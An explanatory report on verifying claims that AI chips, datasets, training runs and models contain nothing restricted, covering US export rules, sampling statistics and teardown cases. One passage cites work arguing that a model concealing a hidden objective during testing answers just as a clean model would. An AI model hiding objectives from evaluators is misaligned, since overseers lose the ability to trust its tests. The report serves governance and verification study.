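# Verifying that AI chips, training runs and models contain nothing restricted

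## What is claimed, and why absence is harder to prove than presence

A claim of absence is a statement that a named restricted thing is not in a chip, a dataset, a training run or an AI model, and played no part in making it. Governments ask for such claims to enforce export controls, and buyers and AI developers exchange them over matters such as copyright and licensing. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier.

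US export law contains a plain example. A company that packages chips takes bare silicon from a chip factory and mounts it, with whatever else the product needs, in a housing that a customer can attach to a circuit board. Such a company can attest that the finished chip "does not contain high-bandwidth memory". High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks that sit right beside the processor and feed it data at the rate that large AI workloads demand. The wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export rule under which this attestation, together with one about the number of transistors, rebuts a presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip. (The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) has since asked the bureau to confirm that the rule remains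 in force.)

This claim is easier to check for a single unit than most claims of absence, because memory stacks are millimetres across and someone who opens the package can see whether any are there. But the packager makes the claim about every unit it ships, and opening one unit shows only what that unit contains.

### Five kinds of claim

A chip may come with a claim that it has no restricted part, like the packager's, or that it has no hidden circuit. A hidden circuit, or hardware Trojan, is one that somebody added or altered without the designer's knowledge, for instance to leak a secret key. It can be tiny compared with the billions of transistors around it, and whoever put it there had good reason to make it look ordinary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking that a scanned chip layout matches the design files among the unsolved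 research problems.

Developers make three further claims about models. The first is that the training run used no restricted data, such as pirated books or code for breaking into computers. The second is that the run used no restricted chips, which matters where export law bars the developer from having them. The third is that the model has no restricted parent, meaning the developer did not start from a copy of someone else's model, or train on that model's outputs, without the right to do so.

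*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data, chip location, computing workloads and model properties as open problems, each with its own research questions.

### What training leaves behind

Claims about models are harder to check than the one about memory, and the reason lies in how training works. A model is a program with a very large set of numbers in it, the weights, which determine what output follows from what input. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the predictions are off, and works out how the error would change if each weight moved a little. That set of slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

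new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

It then takes the next batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, describes large runs as thousands or millions of such steps on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

A model's final weights contain no list of its training data. Each example changed a huge set of numbers by tiny amounts, and later examples changed the same numbers again. An inspector can open a chip package and look for memory stacks, but can't look for a book in a file of weights in the same way, because no row in the file corresponds to one.

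Many proposed checks therefore use the training transcript, which records the run's data in order, its settings and its checkpoints. The transcript helps only if the prover cannot rewrite it afterwards, which cryptographic hashes ensure. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Publishing the hash of a dataset in advance is called a commitment, because the prover cannot later pass off a different dataset as the original.

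If the prover hashes a billion documents as a whole, the verifier needs the entire dataset to check anything. A Merkle tree avoids this. The prover hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. Any change to any document changes the root. To show that one document is in the dataset, the prover provides the document and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, which is about 30 hashes for a billion documents. The verifier uses these to recompute the path up to the root.

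Proving that a document is not in the tree is slightly harder than proving that it is. If the prover sorted the document hashes before building the tree, it can show two adjacent hashes, one below and one above the hash of the missing document. The verifier also needs assurance that the whole tree is sorted. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) design a training record that supports queries about whether a sample was included in a run and whether it was left out.

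Even so, a Merkle tree proves only that a document is absent from the list under the root. The list may omit some of what the developer trained on, and a copy with one changed comma counts as a different document.

### Three requirements

A verifier can prove presence with a single find. An inspector who sees a memory stack in one package has disproved the packager's claim that there are none, whatever the other units contain. The find does have to be sound, however. Membership inference, for example, is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a positive result is not convincing until the accuser shows how rarely the test flags texts that the model never saw. Outsiders cannot measure that rate because they do not know the exact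 contents of the training set and cannot retrain a large model without the text. The paper argues that sound proofs of use are possible by other routes, such as extracting the data from the model or planting marked texts in advance.

No single observation can prove absence. Animal health is probably the field with the longest practice in this, since countries have to show that their herds are free of an infection before other countries will buy their cattle. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) write in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that certainty would require testing every animal with a test that never errs. Since no such test exists and nobody can test every animal at once, they conclude that absolute proof is unattainable and that the most anyone can do is quantify the doubt.

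Chips and models add a condition that hardly arises with cattle, where the test is done on the animal in question. A dataset and a model are separate files, so someone has to show that the model was trained on that dataset. To establish absence, a verifier therefore needs a complete inventory, a reliable test of every item in it, and proof that the inventory belongs to the object in question.

| Claim | Complete inventory of | Test of each item | Link to prove |
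|---|---|---|---|
| No restricted part | Components in every unit shipped | Identify the component | The units inspected are the units sold |
| No hidden circuit | Transistors and wires on the chip | Compare with the design | The chips scanned represent the chips in use |
| No restricted data | Documents from every phase of training | Compare with the restricted material | These documents, and no others, produced these weights |
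| No restricted chips | Machines that did any part of the run | Identify the chip type | The run took place on these machines |
| No restricted parent | Starting weights and all model-generated training text | Compare with the restricted model | This starting point leads to these final weights |

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes how a developer's list of training data could be accurate but incomplete. A developer could train a model first on a private scraped dataset and then on the trust's data, and list only the latter. Every document on the list would pass inspection, and the model would have been trained on them, but the claim that the developer used nothing else would be false. The paper proposes a series of checkpoints going back to the model's first initialisation, so that no earlier phase of training can be left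 out of the record.

At the scale of a country, the same gap can include whole data centres. Baker and colleagues split the verifier's job into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second half covers both spare capacity in known data centres and facilities the verifier doesn't know about. Accounting can close part of the gap, but only for chips the verifier knows about. If the declared work adds up to everything those chips could have done in a month, they had no capacity left for a secret run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls proofs that certain operations did not take place "negative claims". Shavit uses similar logic, showing that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing which runs did.

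A test too weak to detect the restricted item also cannot support a claim of absence. An ordinary X-ray that would reveal a memory stack will not reveal a few altered transistors. Tests that question a model and judge its answers can have a worse problem than weak resolution. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept such tests as sufficient evidence that a capability is present, but not that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals the objective during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had it. Asking more questions of the same kind does not separate the two. Their argument concerns hidden objectives, but it also applies to any restricted ingredient whose traces the prover can suppress while the verifier is looking.

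A developer can break the link between inventory and object by training on one dataset and showing the verifier another. The dataset shown can be complete, and every item in it can pass, even though it was not used to train the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, coined the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. A prover can make the same swap with hardware by sending a clean chip to the laboratory and keeping the altered one in service. An inspection under Shavit's scheme therefore begins by checking that the serial number matches the chip the verifier picked at random.

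### How many checks are enough

A verifier who cannot test everything can test a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the items is bad, that the verifier picks n of them at random, and that the test never errs. Each pick misses the bad items with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all n picks miss is

(1 − f)^n

If 1 chip in 1,000 in a large stock has an altered circuit, the chance that 300 checks miss every altered chip is 0.999^300, or about 74%. Inspecting 300 chips would take a great deal of laboratory work, and the verifier would still probably find nothing. Reducing the chance of a miss to below 5% takes about 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence needs roughly 3/f clean checks, where f is the fraction of chips that are altered.

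Real tests miss some bad items. If a test catches a bad item with probability s, its sensitivity, the formula becomes (1 − f × s)^n. At s = 0.5, the number of checks needed rises from 3,000 to about 6,000. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which looks for flaws in tests of AI agents, worked out sample sizes this way. A flawless reader would need 59 clean transcripts to rule out a violation rate of 5%. The study's plan was to use about 75 transcripts with human graders, assuming they catch 80% of violations, and about 120 with an AI scanner, assuming it catches half. When the scanners were later tested on detecting agents that had obtained the answers, their estimated sensitivities were 70% and 42%. At 42%, about 140 transcripts are needed, so the planned 120 would have been too few.

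The corrected formula still assumes that misses are random and independent from one item to the next. But an adversary who knows the test can build a circuit that the test never detects. Then s is zero and the formula gives 1 for every n, so running more checks adds no evidence that the circuit is absent.

Small lots need fewer checks than the simpler formula gives, because each check removes one item from those still in doubt. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* presents the exact formula and applies it to a consignment of 100 salamanders, 3 of them infected. With a perfect test, 63 checks bring the chance of missing all three below 5%, instead of the 99 from the simpler formula. But to be 95% sure of catching a single altered chip in a lot of 1,000, the verifier has to test 950 of them. Likewise, finding one forbidden document among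 ten million with the same confidence takes 9.5 million checks, so sampling saves little work. Computers can compare every document in a corpus with a list of forbidden ones, but a verifier can't do the same for chips if the test destroys them.

Clustering further increases the number of checks needed. If altered chips come in batches, the verifier learns less from checking twenty chips in one batch than from checking twenty in different batches. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items taken from each cluster and ρ measures how alike the items in a cluster are. With twenty chips taken from each batch and ρ at 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so 3,000 checks become 14,400.

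All of these figures depend on f, which the verifier does not know and must choose. Epidemiologists call it the design prevalence, meaning the lowest plausible level of infection if the infection is present. For AI chips, the verifier can base f on the number of chips a violation would need. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes a world stock of 2.5 billion usable chips and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of catching the violation then requires 580,000 inspections a year if it uses 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it uses 100,000, so larger forbidden projects are easier to rule out. A sampling result can support the claim that the prevalence is below f, but never that it is zero.

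The 95% is the chance that the checks would have found something if the bad fraction were f, not the chance that the stock is clean. Meletis and colleagues distinguish the two, since the chance that the stock is clean depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. Suppose the stock is either clean or has 1 altered chip in 1,000. A verifier who thought these equally likely would, after 3,000 clean checks, put the chance of a clean stock at about 95%. A verifier who had good reason for suspicion and initially put that chance at only 10% would arrive at 69%.

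### Absent under which definition

A verifier can only look for something that has been described, and the prover may prefer a narrow description. This is a problem even for the claim that a chip contains no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security counts any dynamic memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre as controlled HBM, even if it does not meet the industry standard of that name. A packager who took "HBM" to mean only memory built to that standard could state in good faith that a chip contains none, and be wrong under the rule.

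Absence is much harder to define for text. "This book is not in the training data" may mean only that no exact copy is there, or it may also rule out a paraphrase, a translation, a long quotation in a review, or a summary that another model generated after reading the book. A common technical definition counts a text as present if the dataset shares an n-gram with it, meaning a run of n consecutive words or word fragments. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested this definition by training a model, filtering passages it could reproduce out of the data, and training again. Models trained on the filtered data still reproduced some of the passages word for word, even after a stricter filter had also removed near matches. The researchers also built training sets that shared no n-gram with six chosen texts but still taught a model to complete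 those texts verbatim.

In the same experiments, most of the texts that a model could complete were in its training data, so the n-gram definition has some use. But a developer can fully satisfy that definition and still end up with a model that recites the restricted text. A model's recital of a passage also does not alone show that an exact copy was in the data.

The definition also needs a date. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to previously uncontrolled chips after learning that they could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The claim "no restricted chips" can therefore be true of a training run under one year's list but false under the next year's. Meletis and colleagues report that, before a surveillance programme starts, it must fix what counts as a case, which population and period the claim covers, and the design prevalence.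 If a claim about chips or models leaves any of these open, the prover can reinterpret it after something restricted is found.

Parentage may be the hardest of the five to define. A model that began as a copy of another model's weights clearly descends from it, and most people would say the same of a model trained on millions of the other's answers. Descent is less clear when the developer used the other model only to sort or grade training text, or when the training data included public web pages where strangers had pasted its answers. If all these cases count, hardly any developer that trains on recent web text could truthfully claim that its model does not descend from a widely used chatbot.

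## Declarations, certificates and legal presumptions

Sampling and testing always leave some doubt, but an export official still has to decide whether a shipment may leave. Lawmakers therefore decide in advance who is responsible when the facts are uncertain. They can require a particular company to sign a statement that nothing restricted is present, and set a penalty for a false one. They can also create a legal presumption, which is a conclusion that officials draw automatically until someone produces a specified kind of evidence against it. Neither method requires anyone to examine the chip or the dataset, although one recent US rule adds an examination.

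### The US foundry rule

The packager's statement about high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from a January 2025 export rule, often called the foundry due diligence rule. The rule also concerns designers, which draw up the circuits and usually own no factory, and fabricators, or foundries, which make the bare pieces of silicon called dies. US officials wrote it after dies that the Taiwanese fabricator TSMC had made for a Chinese design firm ended up in processors sold by Huawei, which was under a US export ban.

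Until then, a fabricator had to examine an order more closely if the finished product would combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) concluded that this rule left two gaps. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance limit for export. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packager to build it into a product over the limit.

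That limit concerns computing speed. The bureau multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold for the tightest controls. A fabricator cannot easily check this figure for a customer's chip, because it is difficult to work out from a design file and the contract may forbid the fabricator to analyse the file at all. The bureau therefore switched to the manufacturing process, which the fabricator runs, and the number of transistors in the finished package, both of which manufacturers can check.

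Under the rule, a fabricator or packager that wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip meant for data centres. Factories have used such processes since the mid-2010s, so the presumption also covers many processors for phones and laptops. The chip needs a licence unless the exporter can overcome the presumption.

An exporter can overcome the presumption by showing that an approved or "authorized" company designed the chip. The bureau's initial list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. An authorized designer must be based in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, and must have no parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It must also agree to give the fabricator information for quarterly reports to the bureau.

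If the designer has neither status, an attestation about the finished package can serve the same purpose. The fabricator may sign it if it packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries. Otherwise, one of 24 approved packagers may sign. The signer must attest either that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, or that it contains no HBM and stays below a higher limit, which is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 onwards. The text gives no higher limit for 2025, 2026 or 2028, so attesting that there is no HBM doesn't help in those years. The package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors anyway.

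The signer does not have to count anything under a microscope. It can take the number of transistors that the process fits into a square millimetre and multiply by the area of the die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

On a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres comes to 25 billion transistors and passes, while one of 400 square millimetres comes to 40 billion and fails. A package with two of the smaller dies also fails, because the limit applies to the whole package. The formula usually overstates the true number, since no real design fills the silicon completely, so it is a sound way to show that a chip is below the limit. A manufacturer whose chip narrowly fails may instead estimate the number from the layout file with standard design software. With either method, the result holds for the package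 only if the signer has included every die in it.

### Who has to prove what, and to whom

The presumption reverses the burden of proof. Under the older guidance, a fabricator could ship a chip if it saw no warning signs. Now a company that cannot confirm the transistor count must treat the chip as restricted and get a licence before shipping it. The change does not make anyone better at detecting restricted chips.

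The rule also limits whose statements about a chip a fabricator or packager may rely on. The customer's own statement is not enough, because a shell company could sign a false one. US agencies must first vet each signer's export record, ownership, trading history and ability to guard against diversion. Companies based in Macau or an embargoed country cannot join the lists of permitted signers, on the ground that they could be pressured to give fabricators false information. For authorized designers, the fabricator also fills in a form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

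Nearly all of this evidence is about companies and bears only indirectly on the chips. Officials may visit a company before approving it, but the rule does not provide for opening a random sample of packages afterwards. All three requirements for proving absence depend on the approved packager, which supplies the inventory and the test and vouches that the chips it ships are the ones it described.

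The packager is at least well placed to know the transistor count. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's trade body, pointed out that only the company doing the packaging can validate the count, and that a firm that only tests chips cannot. It asked the bureau to restrict eligibility accordingly. But it also noted that when the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the fabricator needs the packager's attestation before it ships the silicon to the packager. No finished package exists at that point, so the packager can only attest to the design it plans to build.

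This seems to me the most serious weakness in the paperwork, because the statement then describes an intention.

 A customer who changes the package after that point leaves a signed statement on file that no longer matches the product.

The association also asked whether "dummy" transistors count. Manufacturers add these non-working transistors to a layout so that etching and polishing come out even, and counting them could put a chip near the limit over it. The association also proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which are unlikely to be useful for training AI. Both requests concern chips that the presumption catches needlessly because it treats every unproven case as restricted.

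### What became of the rule

For more than a year it was unclear whether the foundry rule still had any force. The presumption only establishes what kind of chip a shipment contains. Whether that chip needs a licence depends on its destination, and the requirement for a licence to every destination in the world came from a separate regulation issued the same month, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce that regulation. The House Select Committee on China explained in its chairman's letter of August 2026 that a fabricator could take this to mean it was again allowed to send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the checks. The committee added that, to its knowledge, fabricators including TSMC had kept to the foundry rule anyway.

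In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which moved a deadline for designers under the rule from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a company counts as authorized only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days. The extension suggested that the bureau still considered the rule in force, but it did not settle where a licence was needed.

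The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the presumption about advanced chips. It also adds the missing licence requirement. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), fabricators and packagers now need a licence, whatever the destination, to ship a restricted chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

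The same rule narrows the use of attestations. A statement from the fabricator or packager no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer is in China, in another country to which US law already restricted such chips, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries. The designer itself generally has to be approved or authorized. For designers elsewhere, attestations still overcome the presumption.

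Even if a packager can truthfully state that a chip has 12 billion transistors and no HBM, that statement no longer removes the presumption when the designer is in Singapore. For such designers, the decision now depends on who ordered the chip rather than what it contains. The bureau says it needs this oversight because companies from certain countries could otherwise use advanced factories in third countries without the US government knowing who they are. The change also affects some US partners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel cannot obtain authorized status and face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them.

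The November rule applies a similar presumption to data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the exporter counts as knowing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has legal authority to regulate remote computing, because the bureau had earlier advised that selling computing power fell outside its regulations, and because a bill to extend its powers has not become law. That doubt concerns the data-centre provisions more than the controls on fabricators and packagers. The bureau is taking comments on the whole rule until January 2027, so details may still change.

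### A laboratory test for H200-class chips

A different US rule does require someone other than the seller to examine the chips. Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a processing score below 21,000, on the scale where the older threshold is 4,800, and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the figures in the licence application.

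The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain from the export beyond its fee. It checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to the bureau, which can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Because the exporter chooses the laboratory, a lenient one might attract more business, and the threat of disqualification has to outweigh that incentive.

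Every shipment needs a review, but the laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip, provided that it picks the sample itself. This prevents the exporter from handing over a few specially prepared chips. The rule sets no minimum sample size, though, and a smaller sample provides weaker evidence about the batch. If a laboratory tests 30 chips from a large batch and all pass, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one chip in ten is over the limit. That may be enough for an ordinary production run, because chips of one model share a design and a fault in the specification would affect them all. But the test could easily miss a few faster chips that an exporter had mixed into the batch.

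The test also measures each chip as the exporter delivers it. If a manufacturer used a software setting to slow down a more powerful chip, and the buyer knew how to undo it, the chip would pass and later exceed the limit. The exporter must explain any change in the model's specifications since launch on the application form, which helps somewhat.

Other claims in the same application are not tested in a laboratory. The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military use and that no barred company will have remote access to them. It bases the second claim on the buyer's description of its customer screening. The bureau says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it sees fit, but laboratory testing in the United States cannot establish how a data centre in China will later use the chips.

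### Bans on named makers' parts

Governments also ask their suppliers for claims of absence. Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video-surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and from contracting with companies that use such equipment in important parts of their systems. A contractor has to state, after a "reasonable inquiry", whether it uses such equipment. The procurement regulations define this as an inquiry into information the contractor already has, and expressly exclude any need for an internal or external audit.

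A contractor that reports no banned equipment is therefore reporting the result of a search of its own files. The statement can be honest even if there is a banned camera in the lobby, provided nothing in the files identifies the camera's manufacturer.

Section 5949 of the act for 2023 extends the approach to semiconductors, with a ban that takes effect on December 23, 2027 (Clifford, *SMIC, ChangXin Memory Chips Face Ban in Proposed US Agency Rule*, 2026). It covers products and services that contain chips from SMIC, a Chinese fabricator, or from the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Secretary of Defense or of Commerce can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition*, 2026). In February 2026, the council that writes US procurement regulations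 proposed a rule to carry out the ban, and it took comments until April.

According to DLA Piper (2026), the proposal would require contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into their supply chains and certify with each offer that the product contains no covered chips. A contractor that later found one would have 72 hours to notify the government. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Prohibit Acquisition of Semiconductors from China* (2026) describes a further duty of disclosure in sales to non-government customers, which could extend the proposal's effects well beyond federal contracts.

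This is a much harder claim to verify than the one about Huawei equipment. A video camera has a brand on it, but a server may contain hundreds of chips from dozens of suppliers, and the name on a chip's package is often the seller's rather than that of the factory that made the die. The statute lets contractors rely on their suppliers' certificates without auditing them. If a server contains 500 chips, the certificate for each chip is right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are right is 0.999^500, or about 61%. A contractor who followed the law would still have roughly a two in five chance of signing a false certificate.

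A hardware bill of materials, which lists every component in a product and its maker, could improve on this. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a voluntary framework for writing one. A buyer can search the list for banned companies, including any that the government bans after the sale. An inspector can also compare the list with the circuit board to find components that the list omits. But the list needs to name the factory that made each die, which many suppliers do not know or prefer not to disclose.

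### Declarations about training data

The main disclosure laws for AI training data require developers to say what they used, but not to state that something is absent. Readers can easily overestimate what these laws require.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a summary of the training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of internet domains from which they collected text and images, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. A newspaper can learn from the list that a developer used its site, but a novelist whose small website is not listed learns almost nothing, because the list leaves out the other 90% of domains.

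The Commission's AI Office checks whether a developer has met its duty to publish the summary, and under the Act the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. Under the Act's preamble, however, the office should not go through the training data work by work. The office therefore checks whether the summary exists and is detailed enough, and nobody routinely compares it with the dataset.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets. The law does not assign any agency to inspect datasets and sets no penalty of its own. Developers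 must also say whether they used synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model, but they need not say which model generated them, so the disclosure is little help in determining whether a model has a restricted parent.

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, does certify that restricted material is absent. Its basic certificate states that a developer used no copyrighted work without a licence. The organisation assesses the developer's written description of its data, licences and procedures for keeping other material out. This is a more thorough check than either law provides, because an outsider reads the description and can refuse the certificate. However, the outsider still relies on the developer to list every dataset, and even a careful reading of the licences will not reveal one that the developer left out.

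### What a signature is worth

The obvious criticism of these instruments is that none of them, except the laboratory test for H200-class chips, requires anyone to inspect the chip or the dataset. Someone willing to break an export ban will also be willing to sign a false form. The foundry rule itself acknowledges that customers may do this.

Defenders can reply that a signature ties a named company to a precise statement, so an investigator who later finds an HBM stack in one package knows whom to pursue. In US procurement, the False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a contractor that avoids looking in its own files also takes a risk.

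How well this deters depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a company gains G from a false statement, faces a penalty L if someone finds out, and puts the chance of that at p. Lying pays if

G > p × L

If a false attestation has a 50% chance of being discovered, a penalty of just over twice the gain is enough to deter it, but at 1% the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the gain. Lies about HBM are fairly easy to deter, since anyone who buys one unit and opens it can expose them. A false claim that a chip has no hidden circuit is hard to deter because the circuit may never be found. Claims about training data fall somewhere in between, as employees talk and courts can order a developer to hand over its records.

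The penalty also has to matter to the signer. A shell company set up to place a single order has no reputation or future business to lose, while a large packager could lose its place on the approved list and the customers that depend on it. This is a good reason to accept the packager's word but not the customer's, and it makes lists of approved companies more sensible than they may look to someone who expects the product to be tested.

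Liability does not prevent honest mistakes. A packager that attests to a planned design, or a contractor that passes on a supplier's wrong certificate, may not have meant to deceive anyone, and a heavier penalty would not have given either of them better information. They could have got that only through access to the finished product or the factory's records.

The strongest argument for paperwork is that it is cheap. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the foundry rule would produce 375 additional licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour to fill in, for a total of some 184 hours. The true cost to companies is certainly higher, because someone has to gather the facts first, but it is still small compared with the cost of inspecting thousands of chips in a laboratory. Paperwork can also cover every unit a company ships.

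## Cases in which a claim of absence was tested

Outsiders check few claims of absence, and they usually do so because a journalist, a competitor or a government already suspects something. The claim is often a press statement or marketing copy, which makes it harder to say afterwards whether it was false.

### TSMC silicon in Huawei's AI processors

US export rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020, and both companies say they have done no business with each other since then. Huawei still released a new AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and observers assumed that China's SMIC had made its silicon.

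TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, tested that assumption in 2024. According to heise online's *Surprise*, it bought a Huawei accelerator card and ground down its processor to expose the layers of the die one after another. Each factory's process has its own spacing between transistors and between wires, so analysts can compare a die with others whose maker they know. TechInsights had already traced a Huawei phone processor to SMIC, but concluded that the die on the accelerator card came from TSMC.

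heise online listed three possible explanations for how the die had got there: Huawei had stockpiled dies before the ban, TSMC was still supplying Huawei directly or through someone else, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process very closely. heise online doubted that a front company could have placed the order without TSMC recognising the design, since TSMC had made the 910B's predecessor. TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had contacted the US Department of Commerce about the matter. Huawei denied ever having launched a 910B.

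Later evidence favoured the front-company explanation. In October 2024 news agencies reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die made for Sophgo turned out to match the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025, the same month it issued the foundry rule.

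TechInsights then examined the successor chip, the Ascend 910C, which combines two such dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had released its first analyses to subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that several samples contained TSMC dies and an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both memory makers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

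Estimates of the number of dies vary. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 2.9 million, a figure that also appears in an article KevinK reposted on an industry forum, in *TechInsights Teardown*. The market researcher TrendForce cites a lower estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose sources spoke of more than 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. Neither estimate comes from the teardowns, which cannot show how many other dies exist.

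TechInsights' teardowns cannot show what share of Huawei's production uses TSMC silicon. If an analyst opened three units picked at random and found TSMC dies in all three, the true share could still be as low as 37%, because at that share there is about a 5% chance (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37) that all three would contain them. TechInsights also had to take the units it could get rather than pick them at random.

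The teardowns disproved the assumption that the 910B was an all-Chinese chip. TSMC's statement may still be literally true, because a delivery to Sophgo does not count as one to Huawei. Huawei could have bought the memory before the ban or obtained it later through a third party, and the stacks would look the same in a laboratory either way. An investigator would need sales records as well as a teardown to tell which happened.

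### The alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the US export limits of the time. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and to submit relevant materials (Fortune, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden means of access, and the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely.

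The regulator gave two grounds, which TRT World quoted. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and US experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Neither is definite evidence about the H20, because the first is a proposal for future chips and the second concerns what Nvidia could build. The regulator named no circuit, command or test result in its statement.

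Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips contained no backdoors and gave nobody any means of remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025) reported a second denial a few days later. Neither the Chinese government nor Nvidia had produced evidence that an outsider could check.

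If the regulator knew of a command that disabled an H20, it could have proved this fairly easily by sending the command to a chip in front of independent engineers and giving them the means to repeat the test on a chip they had bought themselves. It could also have demonstrated tracking, because a chip inside a server has to send its position out over some connection, and engineers can record all the traffic leaving an isolated machine.

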